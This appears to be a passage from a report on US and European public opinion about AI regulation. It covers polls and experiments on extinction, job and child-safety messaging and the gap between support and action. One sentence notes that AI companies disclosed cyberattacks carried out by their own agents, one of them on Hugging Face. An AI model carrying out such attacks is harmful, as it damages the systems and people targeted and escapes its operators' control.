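The same calculation for the least fearful people gives about 88%. The difference is only three points because nearly everyone wanted some legal requirements. A question about *how strict* the rules should be separates people much better. This suggests that researchers who measure only general support for regulation may miss a real effect on the kind of regulation people want.

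People's opinions of the EU rules may not have been very firm. About 77% had not heard of the rules before, yet only about 8% answered "don't know" when asked to judge them. Most of those who gave an opinion were presumably reacting to what the interviewer had just told them.

The survey has the same gap as the American one. Fear of uncontrollable AI could reflect a belief that machines will set their own goals, or a belief that governments can't keep up with companies. One question was whether AI will produce work that nobody can distinguish from human work. That question is about ability, and the answers accounted for almost none of the variance in support for legal requirements. No question in the analysis was about feeling, intuition or instinct.

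### Extinction, jobs and children

Campaigners who want more oversight disagree about which dangers to describe. Those who warn of extinction usually ask people to imagine a machine that acts against human wishes, while those who warn about jobs only ask them to imagine one that does the work well enough.

Critics of extinction warnings, including the FrameWorks Institute, worry that the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes. In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. People were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

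This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about others. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. A politician who schedules a hearing on extinction may have to drop one on biased hiring software, even if no voter becomes less worried about bias.

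Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue against extinction warnings for a different reason, that they don't move people to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages, and the person chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This forces people to choose between messages they might otherwise all rate as important.

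Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk, meaning a danger to humanity's survival, came last of the six themes, though respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

Extinction warnings could still persuade some people despite ranking last, because a forced choice only compares messages with each other. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a badly written warning could have done the same for extinction.

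Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological explanations, including that people avoid thinking about their own death and struggle to imagine a danger unlike any they have experienced. They say they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms shape reactions to AI. They favour public campaigning on AI and hope that worries about jobs and children will lead to safety tests and independent audits that also protect against larger disasters. They acknowledge that such a campaign could instead end with something like age limits for chatbots.

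In 2026 polls, more people saw a high risk of everyday harms than of extinction, but the number who feared extinction was not small. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which the share who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs and 33% for human extinction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that when voters have to choose which worries them more, they lean towards economic disruption over loss of human control.

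Fear of extinction also doesn't separate people who want more AI regulation from those who don't. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Most people in both parties thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report on the poll, *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. Many Republicans must therefore want more regulation without seeing a high risk of extinction.

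These results suggest that support for rules depends more on what people think AI can do than on whether they think it has a will of its own. The evidence is indirect, because messages about jobs and messages about extinction differ in how familiar, likely and imminent the harm seems, as well as in the kind of machine they describe. To isolate the effect of beliefs about minds, researchers would need two messages about the same harm. One might say that an AI system emptied people's bank accounts because a thief told it to, and the other that it did so to pursue a goal of its own.

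### From agreement to action

People who tell pollsters that AI needs more regulation may give the issue little further thought. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent. But when Navigator Research asked Americans in October to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, only 21% included AI, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living, 44% for jobs and the economy, and 41% for health care.

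Both answers can be sincere, because a person can call AI regulation urgent without giving anything up, but choosing it as one of five priorities means leaving something else out. AI ranked low in other countries too. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment.

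The share of Americans who see AI as a top issue has grown much faster than the share who want more AI regulation. In Navigator Research's polls, support for more regulation rose from 60% to 66% between December 2025 and October 2026. Over the same period, the share who put AI among their top five issues tripled from 7% to 21%, and most of that increase came after August.

Opinions about the pace of AI seem to have changed little. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, compared with 64% in the later AP-NORC poll. However, 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC results chose one of the three speeds, so opinion could have shifted in either direction despite the similar figures.

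In the months before the October polls, AI companies disclosed cyberattacks by their agents, including the one on Hugging Face. Such news could easily persuade people that AI acts on its own. If it did, the main effect may have been to make people who already wanted regulation care more about it. The Corion experiments measured only agreement, so they would not detect such an effect. But any of several other events in those months could also have raised the priority people give AI, including an election campaign, disputes over data centres and warnings from the heads of AI companies.

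Even people who care about AI may not know what to do about it. About four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither major party on AI, so they would find it hard to choose a candidate over the issue. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job and brought up the robots of *Terminator* himself. But he told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

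Messages about jobs, the most popular campaign theme, seem to have a similar problem. People ranked them as the most likely to make them act. In focus groups, however, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

People's use of AI is also a poor guide to the rules they want. Rutgers reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, although few would let AI make important decisions unsupervised. People can use AI and still want limits on it without being hypocritical, because one person who gives up a chatbot loses its help without slowing the industry, whereas a law would apply to everyone.

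A better test would measure whether people act to support oversight. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about an AI system that follows orders or one that sets its own goals, then offer everyone a real petition for independent audits and count the signatures. If 5% of one group and 6% of the other signed, the experiment would need more than 16,000 people in total to have a good chance of detecting the difference.
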